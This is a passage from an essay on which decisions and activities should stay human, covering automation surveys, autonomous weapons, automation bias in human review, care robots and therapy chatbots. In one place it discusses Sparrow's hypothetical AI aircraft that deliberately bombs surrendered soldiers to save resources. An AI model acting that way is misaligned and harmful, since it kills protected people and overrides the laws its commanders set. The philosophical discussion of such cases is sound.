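Simon Friis and James Riley tried to measure the two kinds of objection in a 2025 working paper, *Performance or Principle*. According to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*, they surveyed 2,357 US adults, who rated a sample of occupations from a list of 940. Participants rated each occupation first for today's AI, and then for an imagined AI that outperforms humans at a lower cost. Friis and Riley also developed a scale for moral repugnance, the perception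 that using AI for something is wrong whatever its benefits.

People supported automating 30 per cent of the occupations with present AI, rising to 58 per cent if AI were better and cheaper, so much of the opposition was about performance. SUFE Academic Newsletter's *People Are Mostly OK With AI Taking Over Many Jobs* (2026) adds that people felt strong moral repugnance towards automating about 12 per cent of the occupations. Examples in the two accounts include clergy, childcare workers, funeral directors, athletes, artists and therapists, whose work Weizenbaum also thought should not be automated.

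That leaves roughly 30 per cent of occupations, which people did not want to automate even with better AI but did not find repugnant to automate. They seem to include nuclear reactor operators, sports doctors and bakers. It's hard to see a moral principle behind wanting human bakers, so people may just prefer bread made by a person. With the reactor operators, people may not have believed in a machine that never fails. If so, some of the opposition that remained in the thought experiment was still about performance.

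The question was also hypothetical, and respondents weren't asked whether a machine should take over their own job. Riley warns that people may be less comfortable once automation happens. The percentages are shares of occupations, so a rare job counts as much as one with millions of workers.

### Which roles Americans would deny to AI

*How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, Pew Research Center, 2025) reports on a June 2025 survey of 5,023 US adults from a panel that Pew recruits by random sampling of home addresses. Pew asked them whether AI should play a big role, a small role or no role at all in ten areas. The share who chose "no role at all" was 73 per cent for advising people about their faith in God, 66 per cent for judging whether two people could fall in love, 60 per cent for decisions about how to govern the country, and 47 per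 cent for selecting jurors. It was only 22 per cent for identifying suspects in a crime and 12 per cent for forecasting the weather.

These answers don't show whether people object on principle or doubt that AI would perform well, because nobody asked them to imagine an AI that was good at the job. Someone may reject AI matchmaking because they think love should be left to people, or because they think no machine could predict it. A general principle against machines in criminal justice also doesn't easily explain the results for suspects and jurors, since misidentifying a suspect can put an innocent person in prison.

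Public support for automation depends heavily on exactly what people are asked. In the Pew survey, 46 per cent accepted at least a small role for AI in mental health support and 36 per cent wanted none, while Friis and Riley found that people rejected automating therapists. Both results make sense if many people would let a machine help a therapist but not replace one. In Friis and Riley's survey, about 94 per cent favoured using current AI to assist human workers. Much of the opposition to automation may therefore be a demand that a person stay involved.

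The 2026 surveys mostly measure general worry about AI. Pew Research Center surveyed 3,488 US adults in June 2026 and found that 52 per cent were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 50 per cent a year earlier. In Pew's *More Americans think AI will take people's jobs than 2 years ago*, 71 per cent expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64 per cent in 2024.

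*Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of attitudes to military AI in nine countries, measures principled opposition separately. Participants said how much they agreed that autonomous weapons violate fundamental ethical norms, that using lethal ones is morally unacceptable, and that machines should never make life-and-death decisions "without human control". A person could agree with the last statement and still accept a weapon that an officer supervises.

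In *Moral Repugnance and Artificial Intelligence*, Chan and Kurtis (2026) have registered an experiment closer to the asylum case. They plan to ask about 1,500 US adults how much better AI would have to be before they accepted it in roles such as judging, with or without human oversight. If someone names a figure, good enough performance could outweigh their objection, even if they had called it a matter of principle.

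### Which tasks workers would hand over

Workers know what their own tasks involve, and they have more to lose. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025) collected ratings of 844 tasks that people do on a computer from 1,500 US workers in 104 occupations between January and May 2025. For each task, workers imagined that an AI system could do all of it and rated how much they would want it to, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (entirely). Before answering, they had to think about how much they enjoyed the task and whether they might lose their job.

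The average rating was above 3 for 46.1 per cent of the tasks. When workers were open to automation, their most common reason, given in 69 per cent of cases, was that it would free their time for more valuable work. In arts, design and media, only 17.1 per cent of tasks got a rating above 3. One worker there wanted help with tedious parts of the work but "no content creation". This fits the repugnance that Friis and Riley found towards automating artists, although the artists may also have been protecting their income.

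Whether workers wanted to give up a task had little to do with how well machines could do it. Workers' ratings had a correlation of only 0.17 with those of 52 AI experts, who judged what AI could already do. On 47.5 per cent of tasks, workers also wanted more human involvement than the experts thought necessary. AI has improved a great deal since then, so the experts' ratings are out of date. The workers' ratings should be less affected, because workers were asked about a system that could already do the whole task.

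In interviews about how they imagined using AI at work, 28 per cent of workers expressed fears or other negative feelings. Of these, 45 per cent doubted that AI was accurate or reliable enough, 23 per cent feared for their jobs, and 16 per cent objected that AI lacked human qualities. This last objection is the closest to Weizenbaum's, and fewer than 5 per cent of all the workers raised it, though nobody had asked them directly whether any task should be reserved for humans on principle.

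The fear of losing a job does not fit neatly into the distinction between performance and principle. It is a principled objection by definition, because it would remain even if the machine were perfect, and it gets worse as the machine improves. But it is about who gains from automation, not about the task. An accountant who fears for her income might drop her objection in return for a generous pension, but a priest who thinks that a machine must not hear confession would not.

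### Why discomfort is not yet a moral reason

A majority's discomfort shows that many people object to using a machine for a task, but not what is wrong with doing so. In *What Makes AI Applications Acceptable or Unacceptable?* (2025), relying on a robot to care for an elderly parent and being consistently rude to a voice assistant both got an average rating of 2.82. What is wrong with them can hardly be the same, since the first could harm a frail person and the second has no obvious victim. Similarly, Friis and Riley's repugnance scale can show that people consider something wrong regardless of its benefits, but not whether they are right.

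Majorities have also been badly wrong about what to forbid. For much of the twentieth century, most white Americans disapproved of marriage between black and white people, and many would have called it a matter of principle. Their discomfort was sincere, but it was not a good reason to forbid such marriages. The ban harmed the couples, just as a ban on the asylum machine would harm applicants, and a survey of US adults includes few people waiting for asylum.

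Discomfort still matters. If a robot undertaker would distress a grieving family, they have a good reason to hire a person, but that doesn't justify a law that stops other families from choosing the robot. In a democracy, voters may also be entitled to keep a public office human even if they can't fully explain why. And strong, stable discomfort that persists when people imagine a perfect machine may be a sign of a moral reason that nobody has yet stated well. But someone then has to find that reason. To support the 73 per cent who want AI to play no role in advising people about their faith, they would have to explain what a believer loses by taking a machine's advice, and why that matters even if the believer asked for it.

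## Which decisions about other people should a human make?

People can ignore bad spiritual advice from a machine, but they can't ignore a prison sentence or a missile. When a decision imposes force, punishment or serious loss on people who never agreed to it, they may have a claim about who makes it as well as whether it is correct. Philosophers and lawyers have studied this claim most closely in the case of weapons.

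### Who answers for a machine's killing?

In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control. To control an action, they must know the relevant facts and be able to choose differently. An ordinary machine's operating manual passes control from the manufacturer to the user. Someone who burns down his house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

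A machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory upsets this arrangement. Matthias imagines an advanced version of AIBO, Sony's robot dog, that learns to save battery power by galloping and injures a small child. The parents didn't tell it to gallop, and the manufacturer couldn't have predicted this. This may be a *responsibility gap*, a harm that a machine causes and for which we can't fairly hold any person responsible. Matthias thinks such errors are unavoidable in machines that learn by trial and error.

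The robot dog is not a very convincing case. Its manufacturer could not have foreseen the gallop, but it could have foreseen that a toy experimenting with its own movements might hit a child, and it could have limited the toy's speed. We usually ask whether people could have foreseen the kind of harm, not exactly how it would happen.

*Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007) makes a related argument about war. It describes an aircraft run by an AI system that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons, perhaps because guarding prisoners would take too many resources. The programmers designed the system to make its own choices, so blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their adult children do. The commanding officer sent the aircraft but didn't control its choice of target. We can't punish the machine unless it can suffer in a way we would take seriously.

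Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to control fully but too immature to be held responsible. He concludes that using these weapons is unethical, because we owe it even to our enemies that someone can be held responsible for their deaths.

However, Sparrow's argument applies to machines more independent than the weapons he lists. He says that a fully autonomous agent has in some sense chosen its own ends, which is step 5 of the five-step scale. A missile that searches an area for tanks chooses targets to serve a goal its commander set, so the attack is still the commander's. The missile may be unpredictable, but Sparrow accepts that unpredictability alone would make it much like long-range artillery. An officer who fires artillery takes responsibility for the risk that a shell will land in the wrong place.

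For machines somewhere in between, Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, reject the comparison with child soldiers. Joseph Kony's Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed children, and nobody doubts that Kony is responsible for the killings they committed. Anyone who gives a dangerous task to an agent that can't do it competently is negligent and therefore responsible for what follows.

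Simpson and Müller think a smaller gap remains. Engineers build a bridge to a *tolerance level*, the degree of reliability that justifies its cost. If a once-in-300-years rainstorm sweeps away a sound bridge, nobody is to blame for the deaths. Similarly, a weapon that meets a reasonable standard could kill the wrong person without anyone being to blame. They think the important question is whether the weapon distributes risk fairly, and that governments have to set the standard.

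A victim's family could then at least find out who set the standard and who decided to use the weapon. In a 2013 report to the UN Human Rights Council, the South African lawyer Christof Heyns discussed how states could make this easier by assigning responsibility before using a weapon, fitting it with recording devices and reviewing the footage after every killing. He also noted that commanders are legally responsible for a subordinate's crime only if they knew or should have known about it, and that they may not understand a robot's programming well enough to be held responsible for what it does.

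If states solved these problems, the responsibility gap would be a reason to regulate weapons rather than ban them. The objection is also largely about how well the machines perform, because if they never killed unlawfully, there would be no crimes to answer for. Sparrow wants someone to answer for lawful deaths too, but the officer who sent the machine could do that.

### Arkin's more careful soldier

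The roboticist Ronald Arkin argues that autonomous weapons could eventually behave more ethically in battle than human soldiers and might commit fewer war crimes. A soldier who can't tell whether a stranger is armed may shoot out of fear, whereas a robot could move closer and wait until someone fired at it. Robots also don't take revenge for dead friends. Arkin has proposed an "ethical governor", software that would block any attack that broke the laws of war. In a guest post for IEEE Spectrum, *Warfighting Robots Could Reduce Civilian Casualties*, he argues that using such weapons may be a moral imperative if they can reduce casualties.

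Nobody has yet shown that this claim about performance is true. Recognising a tank is much easier than recognising that a wounded man is trying to surrender, or judging how many civilian deaths a military advantage would justify. Heyns suggested a test in which experts would compare the results of machine and human targeting without knowing which was which.

Even a machine that passed might not save lives overall. Governments may go to war more readily if they don't have to risk their own soldiers. If each war killed half as many people but there were three times as many wars, total deaths would rise by 50 per cent. *Crimes of dispassion* argues that delegating violence to machines can also dehumanise the people who use them, because killing becomes authorised, routine and technical.

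An army could fit the ethical governor to a weapon that a soldier fires instead of an autonomous one, so that the governor could stop an unlawful attack but never start one. This would prevent many of the crimes that worry Arkin. A soldier would be too slow in some cases, such as when a ship has seconds to destroy an incoming missile, but the target is then usually another weapon rather than a person.

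### What dignity adds

Many opponents of autonomous weapons would object to them even if Arkin is right and machines prove better than soldiers at sparing civilians. *Autonomous weapon systems* (2018), from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), quotes the philosopher Peter Asaro, who thinks a ban is necessary to preserve human morality, dignity, justice and law. Human Rights Watch objects that these weapons would reduce people to data points.

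*Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life* (Heyns, 2017) gives the fullest version of the argument. Heyns separates whether machines can choose targets properly from whether they should, even if they can. The second question matters for enemy soldiers as well as civilians. The laws of war may permit an army to kill a soldier, but the soldier keeps his other rights, including the right to dignity.

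Heyns thinks that respecting this right requires a person to consider whether killing is necessary in the particular case. In 2013 he said that "war without reflection is mechanical slaughter", according to UN News' *UN human rights expert urges global pause in creation of robots*. Whoever programs or activates a fully autonomous weapon decides in advance, without knowing the circumstances in which it will kill. Heyns compares this to a mandatory death penalty, which many people consider a violation of the right to life because the legislature has condemned the defendant before a judge hears the case.

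This objection is principled, but it also applies to much of ordinary war. A gunner who shells a map reference twenty kilometres away knows nothing about the people there. *Robots and Respect: A Response to Robert Sparrow* (2016) makes a similar point about Sparrow's later claim that autonomous weapons fail to show respect for enemy combatants. It argues that autonomous weapons do not really differ from accepted weapons in this way.

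Heyns could answer that the gunner, or the officer who gave the order, at least decides that this target is worth attacking today. But that is a difference of degree, and his own view allows for degrees. He requires human deliberation somewhere in the process that leads to an attack, but not a human decision before every shot. A commander has arguably deliberated enough if he activates a weapon for ten minutes over a column of tanks, but not if he releases it over a city for a month.

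The argument is weaker when civilians' lives are at stake. Suppose soldiers kill ten civilians in every hundred raids on a certain kind of target, and machines would kill four. Sending soldiers out of respect for the enemy fighters' dignity would then lead to the deaths of six more civilians, who have dignity too. Heyns accepts this and would still forbid full autonomy. I find that easier to defend in policing, where officers can often arrest a suspect instead of killing him, than in a battle where an army will attack either way.

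### Judges who could stand in the dock

Courts usually have more time than armies, and the people they judge are present or represented. Tasioulas (2022) argues in *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics* that we care about how an institution reaches a decision as well as about the result. A cancer patient mainly wants the most accurate diagnosis and may not mind whether it comes from a doctor or a machine. But a defendant may lose something when a robot judge sends him to prison, even if the robot is less biased than a human judge. Tasioulas thinks the loss is one of reciprocity between citizens. A defendant is also entitled to reasons he can understand, from someone who can answer for them.

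Engineers might be able to supply reasons for a machine's decisions, but reciprocity is harder. In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), the law professors Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson argue that in a democracy, those who judge should also be liable to judgment. A juror can think that she might have been the one on trial, and this makes the verdict a form of self-government. A machine can't exchange places with the defendant because it can't go to prison. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson expect the argument that humans catch machines' mistakes to weaken as machines improve.

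*Role reversibility* explains the jury well, and also why people object to a ruler who is above the law, however wise his verdicts. But its argument doesn't support human decisions everywhere. The official who decides an asylum claim is usually a citizen whom the state could never deport, so she can't exchange places with the applicant any more than a machine can. She might have been born elsewhere, but that makes the roles reversible only in imagination. The argument for a human judge is therefore stronger in criminal trials than in asylum hearings, where a mistake can be just as serious.

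It also gives little guidance on machines that only advise. A judge who reads a machine's estimate of the risk that a defendant will flee can still be put on trial herself, but whether she is still the one judging depends on how she uses the estimate.

### Huq's case against a right to a human decision

Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, doubts that people should have a general right to a human decision. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), he examines the usual arguments for one, such as the chance to take part and to receive reasons, and finds that they don't reliably favour humans. Human judges can be opaque too, and the reasons they write down may not be their real ones. People also design the machine, choose its data and decide where to use it. He instead proposes a right to a well-calibrated machine decision that respects privacy, equality and due process.

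A risk score is calibrated if it matches how often the predicted event happens. If a machine gives 1,000 defendants a 30 per cent risk of missing their trial, about 300 should miss it. An overconfident official may do much worse, and a defendant she wrongly detains gains little from her being human. For parking fines, tax assessments and most benefit claims, Huq's alternative, a right to a well-calibrated machine decision, is more useful than a right to a human decision if that means waiting six months for a tired official.

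Calibration can't determine, though, whether a 30 per cent risk is high enough to justify locking someone up before trial. Tasioulas notes that bail decisions also involve the seriousness of the charge and the effect of detention on the accused's dependants, and that there may be no single best way to weigh these. Someone has to choose a threshold, and Moor wanted to keep computers from setting that kind of priority between values. Legislators could set one threshold for everyone, as they set speed limits, and leave the calculation to the machine. Huq's criticism also doesn't fully answer Brennan-Marquez and Henderson, because even a perfectly calibrated machine would not be the defendant's equal.

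### The law in late 2026

European law already contains something like the right Huq criticises. Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based *solely* on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The article makes exceptions for contracts, decisions that other laws authorise, and explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, people can still ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

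How far the rule reaches depends on the word "solely". In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that when a credit agency produces a score, that can itself be an automated decision if lenders draw strongly on it. Britain relaxed its version of the rule in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which counts a decision as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement". Under either law, a decision should still count as solely automated if an official clicks "approve" without looking at the case.

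For high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, credit, asylum and courts, Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires a design that lets people understand the system's limits, disregard its output and stop it. It does not generally require a person to make each decision. These duties do not apply yet. According to the National Law Review, an amending law that entered into force in July 2026 moved their start to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover. The Act doesn't apply to military systems.

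In September 2026, California banned firing decisions made by AI alone. The ban protects workers more if the manager who confirms the AI's choice must look into the case herself, because an employee with a good explanation then has a chance to give it. If she only has to sign, the ban mostly changes who is formally responsible for the decision.

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. Governments have discussed them since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, and a group of experts is due to report to a review conference in November 2026. The group works by consensus, so a single country can block a result. In December 2024, the UN General Assembly voted by 166 to 3 to hold further consultations, but such a vote can't bind the countries that build the weapons. The Red Cross wants a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that target people.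 It also wants limits on where and for how long armies may use the rest.

The main commitments on nuclear weapons are political statements. The United States, Britain and France said in 2022 that they would keep humans in control of all actions critical to decisions about nuclear use. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. These commitments still allow a machine to produce the warning that a leader has to act on. Petrov had to decide whether to believe a computer's warning. If a leader always believed such warnings, their control over the decision would be only formal.

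### Does the person in the process decide?

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. People may follow a recommendation that other evidence contradicts, or overlook a problem because the machine didn't report it.

A law that only required a person to make hiring decisions would be satisfied even if that person followed a biased AI system. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues asked 528 people to choose between job candidates of different races, using CVs matched for quality. Some participants got recommendations from a simulated AI system that favoured one race. Without AI, or with an unbiased system, participants chose candidates of each race at equal rates. With a biased system, they favoured the same group as the system up to 90 per cent of the time. They were not making real appointments, and employers might take more care.

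Training may not be enough to prevent this. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi, Ali and colleagues studied 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. Each doctor worked through six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors into the advice on three cases. Those doctors averaged 73 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85 per cent for the others. The experiment measured the harm from bad advice, so it doesn't show that doctors would do better with no advice.

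People also defer when they believe lives are at stake. In *Overtrust in AI recommendations about whether or not to kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), participants briefly saw images marked as enemies or civilians. They then had to identify one and decide whether to fire a missile from a simulated drone. A robot then gave a random opinion. When it disagreed with them, participants changed their minds about two thirds of the time, and their accuracy fell from about 70 per cent to about 50 per cent. Because the images were hard to remember, it was sensible for participants to doubt their first answers, but not to defer to random advice.

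Other experiments suggest that the problem isn't specific to machines. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants. Participants made decisions about teachers' contracts using predictions of the teachers' performance. They were no more likely to follow a prediction from an algorithm than the same one from a human expert. But a faulty algorithm can give the same bad advice across a whole country, in many more cases than one human expert could handle.

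Officials don't always defer to algorithms. In a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) randomly varied whether a judge saw an algorithm's risk assessment before deciding on bail. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* reports that seeing the assessment did not significantly improve the accuracy of the judge's decisions, and that the algorithm alone would generally have done worse than the judge.

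Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan used a computer system to accuse people of unemployment fraud. A later state review found that about 85 per cent of the accusations the system made alone were wrong. When staff had been involved, about 44 per cent were still wrong, and thousands of people faced false accusations that an official had handled. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, so we can't credit the staff with the whole improvement.

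In war there may be even less time. In 2024, unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told +972 Magazine that they had spent about 20 seconds on each target that a system called Lavender marked in Gaza, mainly to check that the target was a man. They believed the system was wrong about 10 per cent of the time. The Israeli army disputed the account and said that analysts examined targets independently. If the officers' account is accurate, a person approved each attack without making the judgement that Heyns thinks every target is owed.

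### When review makes decisions worse

Even an attentive reviewer can add more errors than she removes, like the official who checked the asylum machine's decisions. Suppose a share e of the machine's decisions are wrong. The reviewer corrects a share c of these and wrongly reverses a share r of the correct ones. Review reduces the number of errors only if

e × c > (1 − e) × r

For the asylum official, e was 8 per cent, c was 37.5 per cent and r was 7.6 per cent. With the same e and c, she would have done more good than harm only if r had been below about 3.3 per cent. If the machine got only 1 per cent of claims wrong and c stayed the same, r would have to be below about 0.4 per cent.

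As machines get better, it becomes harder for a person to improve on their decisions by checking every one. A government that requires human review only to reduce mistakes may therefore eventually have to drop the requirement. It has a reason to keep the requirement if it wants a responsible person, or an equal of the person affected, to make the decision, but then the reviewer has to do more than catch an occasional error.

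Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examined 41 such policies and found that people mostly can't provide the oversight the policies require. Green also argues that promising oversight makes it easier for governments to adopt bad algorithms and to blame front-line staff when the algorithms fail. He thinks that before an agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to show that the algorithm is suitable and that the proposed oversight works.

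### What meaningful human control would require

Many opponents of autonomous weapons now ask for *meaningful human control*. *Ethical and legal case against autonomy in weapons systems* describes an apparent shift in the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots from demanding a ban to demanding this kind of control, though a strict reading of the phrase would rule out much the same weapons as a ban. Heyns says humans have meaningful control when they make the real decisions, to the extent that we can hold them accountable if something goes wrong.

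The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven made the idea more precise in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). Their *tracking* condition requires the system to respond to the relevant facts and to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it. Their *tracing* condition requires that we can trace its actions to at least one person who understands both the system and their own moral responsibility for it. A drone that keeps attacking after the enemy surrenders fails the tracking condition if its commander would have wanted it to stop. It fails the tracing condition if nobody who built or launched it understood how it recognised a surrender.

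A missile-defence system could meet these conditions without a person approving each shot if its operators understood it, used it only where no passenger aircraft could appear and could switch it off. Human approval of each target may not be enough to meet them if one person approves 200 an hour. Sparrow predicted that requiring such approval would become a disadvantage as battles got faster, because weapons that needed it would lose to weapons that didn't. Under this pressure, militaries are more likely to keep control over where, when and against what a weapon operates than over each shot, though rivals who accept no limits would still have an advantage.

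In courts and offices, people's control over decisions made with a machine's help depends on their working conditions. An asylum official needs the applicant's own evidence, not just the machine's summary of it, and enough time to read it. She also needs to be able to disagree with the machine without having to justify herself more than when she agrees. If her manager treats only her disagreements as problems, she will soon stop overruling the machine.

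The government could test whether an asylum official is really deciding or just approving recommendations. Airport security services already insert fake images of weapons into X-ray scans to see whether screeners notice them. An asylum office could plant 50 wrong recommendations among 1,000 old cases. If officials corrected only five of them, their approval would add little, even if it legally counted as a human decision.

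The order in which people and machines work matters too. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested ways of presenting AI advice on 199 people. Participants relied less on wrong recommendations when they had to think first, for instance by deciding before they saw the advice, than when the advice was simply explained. They still relied on some wrong recommendations, and they gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced this reliance most.

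Officials who must judge every claim before seeing the machine's recommendation will save little time. The government would have to pay nearly as many officials as before, and the machine would serve as a second opinion. That cost is hard to justify for parking fines, but much easier to justify when the state is deciding whether to imprison someone or send them back to a country where they may be tortured.

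## Which activities lose their value when a machine does them?

Some activities lose their value when a machine does them because people want the experience itself. An article in The Conversation imagines a robot assistant that offers to go on holiday in its owner's place. The trip would be cheaper and safer, since the robot can travel as cargo, runs on electricity and speaks every local language, but nobody would accept the offer. By contrast, a machine that rules on an asylum claim still produces a ruling, and people can argue about whether that is good enough.

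Holidays and apologies have *constitutive value*, the value an activity has only because a person does it, whatever it produces. Suppose software detects from Anna's messages that she has offended her brother, then writes and sends him a graceful apology while she is asleep. He may feel better, but Anna hasn't apologised, and she may not know that she offended him. If she had asked for a draft, thought about it and sent it because she meant it, she would have apologised with some help.

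A preference for handmade things is different. Someone who buys a mug sold as handmade and learns it came from a factory may want her money back, but she still has a mug, whereas Anna's brother no longer has an apology once he learns how the message reached him. A mug the buyer's daughter made at school is more like the apology, because the buyer values it for who made it.

Constitutive value is easy to overstate. Driverless cars might take away the joy of driving, as The Conversation also warns, for people who drive for pleasure, but a commuter stuck in traffic only wants to get to work. The article also recalls lift operators, who could help passengers with heavy bags or cheer up a lonely one. Passengers did lose something when buttons replaced the operators, but they can have reason to want company without having reason to want a person to press the buttons.

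### Friendship, worship, art and play

A friend's company matters partly because the friend could have spent the evening elsewhere. A companion chatbot has no such choice and would be just as warm to anyone else who opened the app. It can still give good advice and be fun to talk to, but a user who thinks it is fond of her is probably mistaken. A machine that had feelings and could choose to leave might be a real friend.

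A four-week trial published in 2025 did not settle whether chatbots crowd out human friends. Researchers from MIT and OpenAI randomly assigned 981 people to text or voice versions of ChatGPT and to different kinds of conversation. Participants who used the chatbot more each day tended to be lonelier at the end and to socialise less. But they chose how long to talk, so the loneliness may have caused the heavy use.

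Whether a machine can take over an act of worship depends on what believers think the act is for. Many Tibetan Buddhists believe that turning a wheel filled with written mantras has much the same effect as reciting them, and they use water, wind and electric motors to turn some wheels. But if a Christian prays to express gratitude, a recording that plays while she is at work doesn't express it. Advice about faith, from which most Americans in the Pew survey wanted to exclude AI, is different because it can be good or bad whoever gives it.

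In art, the maker and the audience can lose different things. A retired teacher who paints on Sundays loses nothing when a machine paints better, because she wants to do the painting herself, and her idea of a good picture may change as she works. Someone who needs a picture for a hotel corridor may lose nothing either. But a listener who is moved by a song about a dead child, and then learns that no person wrote it, may feel cheated even though the song sounds the same. The loss is smaller than it first seems, because a professional songwriter might have invented the story too, but the songwriter would at least have known what grief is.

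Games are the clearest case. In *The Grasshopper* (1978), the philosopher Bernard Suits describes playing a game as a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. Taking a taxi to the finish line of a marathon would be faster than running, but it wouldn't count as completing the marathon.

### Care when nobody else is coming

An old man who needs help getting out of bed mainly wants to get up without falling, and a machine may be gentler than a tired nurse. He may also want someone to notice and care that he is quieter than yesterday. Robert Sparrow and Linda Sparrow (*In the hands of machines?*, 2006) argue that almost every task in the care of older people involves social and emotional needs that robots can't meet. They consider it unethical to try to replace real social contact with a robot's imitation of it.

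Sherry Turkle, an MIT professor who studies people's relationships with technology, once brought a robot shaped like a baby seal to a home for the elderly. A woman began telling it about losing her child. The robot seemed to look into her eyes and follow what she said, and she was visibly comforted. Many people found this wonderful, but Turkle found it painful to watch because the robot knew nothing about life or death.

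But the woman may have had nobody else to tell, since many old people go for days without a visitor. If she knew that the seal was a machine, it is hard to see how she was wronged, because people also take comfort from novels they know are invented. The objection is stronger if a resident with dementia believes that the seal is alive, though nurses sometimes comfort such patients with dolls.

Sparrow and Sparrow's argument about money is harder to answer. They expect economic pressure to make care homes cut staff hours when machines take over physical work. Suppose staff spend 45 minutes a day lifting, washing and feeding each resident, and 15 minutes talking with them. If a machine takes over the physical work and the home keeps its staff, each resident can have four times as much conversation. If the home cuts the staff time saved instead, residents get at most 15 minutes and lose any chat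 they had while being washed. The reply that a resident has nobody else coming may be true in a particular case today, but the machine could put many more residents in that position.

### Therapy by chatbot

Michael Heinz, Nicholas Jacobson and colleagues at Dartmouth College published a randomised trial of a therapy chatbot called Therabot in 2025. They recruited 210 adults with symptoms of depression or anxiety, or at high risk of an eating disorder. About half used Therabot for four weeks, and the others went on a waiting list. Users' depression symptoms fell by an average of 51 per cent and their anxiety symptoms by 31 per cent, clearly more than in the waiting-list group. Users rated their bond with Therabot about as highly as patients usually rate theirs with a human therapist.

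The trial does not show that Therabot is as good as a therapist, because no participants saw a therapist instead. Staff also monitored the conversations for safety, which a company with millions of users might not do. But for someone who can't get a therapist, the waiting list is the right comparison. If a patient wants therapy in order to recover, whether she objects to a chatbot should depend mainly on how well it works.

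In August 2025, Illinois banned offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists may use AI for administrative work, but they may not let it talk to clients therapeutically or make treatment decisions on its own. Each violation can cost up to $10,000. The state's licensing department said the law would protect patients from unqualified products and protect the jobs of human therapists.

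Protecting patients is a reasonable ground for a ban while few products have been through a trial, but it would also support exempting those that pass one. The law exempts self-help material that doesn't claim to be therapy, so it may keep a tested product like Therabot off the market without affecting a general chatbot that people confide in. Utah passed a milder law the same year. It requires mental health chatbots to disclose that they are machines and restricts what companies may do with users' data, but still lets patients decide whether to use them.

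### Who gets the credit?

Work can also matter to the person who does it. The philosophers John Danaher and Sven Nyholm argue that automation threatens people's achievements at work, and with them part of what makes work meaningful. On their account, an achievement is greater if the result is more valuable, if the person contributed more to it through her own actions rather than luck, if it took more effort, and if she did it voluntarily.

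Suppose an engineer used to spend eight months designing a bridge and now approves a machine's design in an afternoon. The new bridge may be better, but she contributed much less to it and put in little effort. Danaher and Nyholm call this an *achievement gap*, the counterpart of a responsibility gap, because something good happens and nobody deserves much credit for it. *Workplace automation without achievement gaps*, a reply to them, accepts that automation threatens achievement but argues that the idea of a gap rests on conceptual ambiguities. The comparison with responsibility gaps is also imperfect, because a family whose son was killed by a machine has a complaint if nobody answers for his death, but people who cross a good bridge have no complaint if nobody deserves praise for it.

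People often point out that humans still play chess, although a computer beat the world champion in 1997. Players want to find good moves themselves and beat other people, and neither requires being better than a machine. But some players do care whether a machine is better. Lee Sedol, an 18-time world champion at Go, lost 4–1 to the program AlphaGo in 2016. When he retired in 2019, he said that even if he became number one, he would no longer be at the top.

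Chess is also a poor guide to most jobs. Tournament organisers ban computers because the audience wants to see what people can do, but a city that orders a bridge doesn't usually care whether a person or a machine designs it. If a researcher spent ten years finding a treatment that a machine could have found in a day, her effort would be impressive, but patients would have suffered for a decade so that she could make the discovery herself. The loss of achievement is therefore rarely a good reason to keep machines from doing useful work. It is a better reason to make sure people have the time and money to do difficult things elsewhere, especially since, as The Conversation points out, a job may be some people's only source of satisfaction.

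### Moral deskilling

People can also lose the ability to do what they no longer practise. In *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age* (2015), the philosopher Shannon Vallor applies this to character. Following Aristotle, she holds that people learn good moral judgement by practising it, as they would a craft. A daughter who looks after her father learns when to insist that he eats and when to leave him alone. If a robot looks after him, she may never learn this. Vallor calls such a loss *moral deskilling*, though she thinks technology could also help people practise moral skills.

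The loss of a skill is a different objection from the loss of constitutive value because it concerns what happens afterwards, and it matters only if someone will need the skill. Surveyors no longer have to calculate with tables of logarithms, and this has caused no problems. Moral judgement can't become obsolete in this way. The daughter still has to decide how to treat her children and colleagues, and whether the robot is treating her father well. Vallor's objection would therefore remain even if the robot were a perfect carer. But her claim is hard to test because it is about character over many years. The best evidence of deskilling is about professional and academic skills.

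### Doctors after AI assistance

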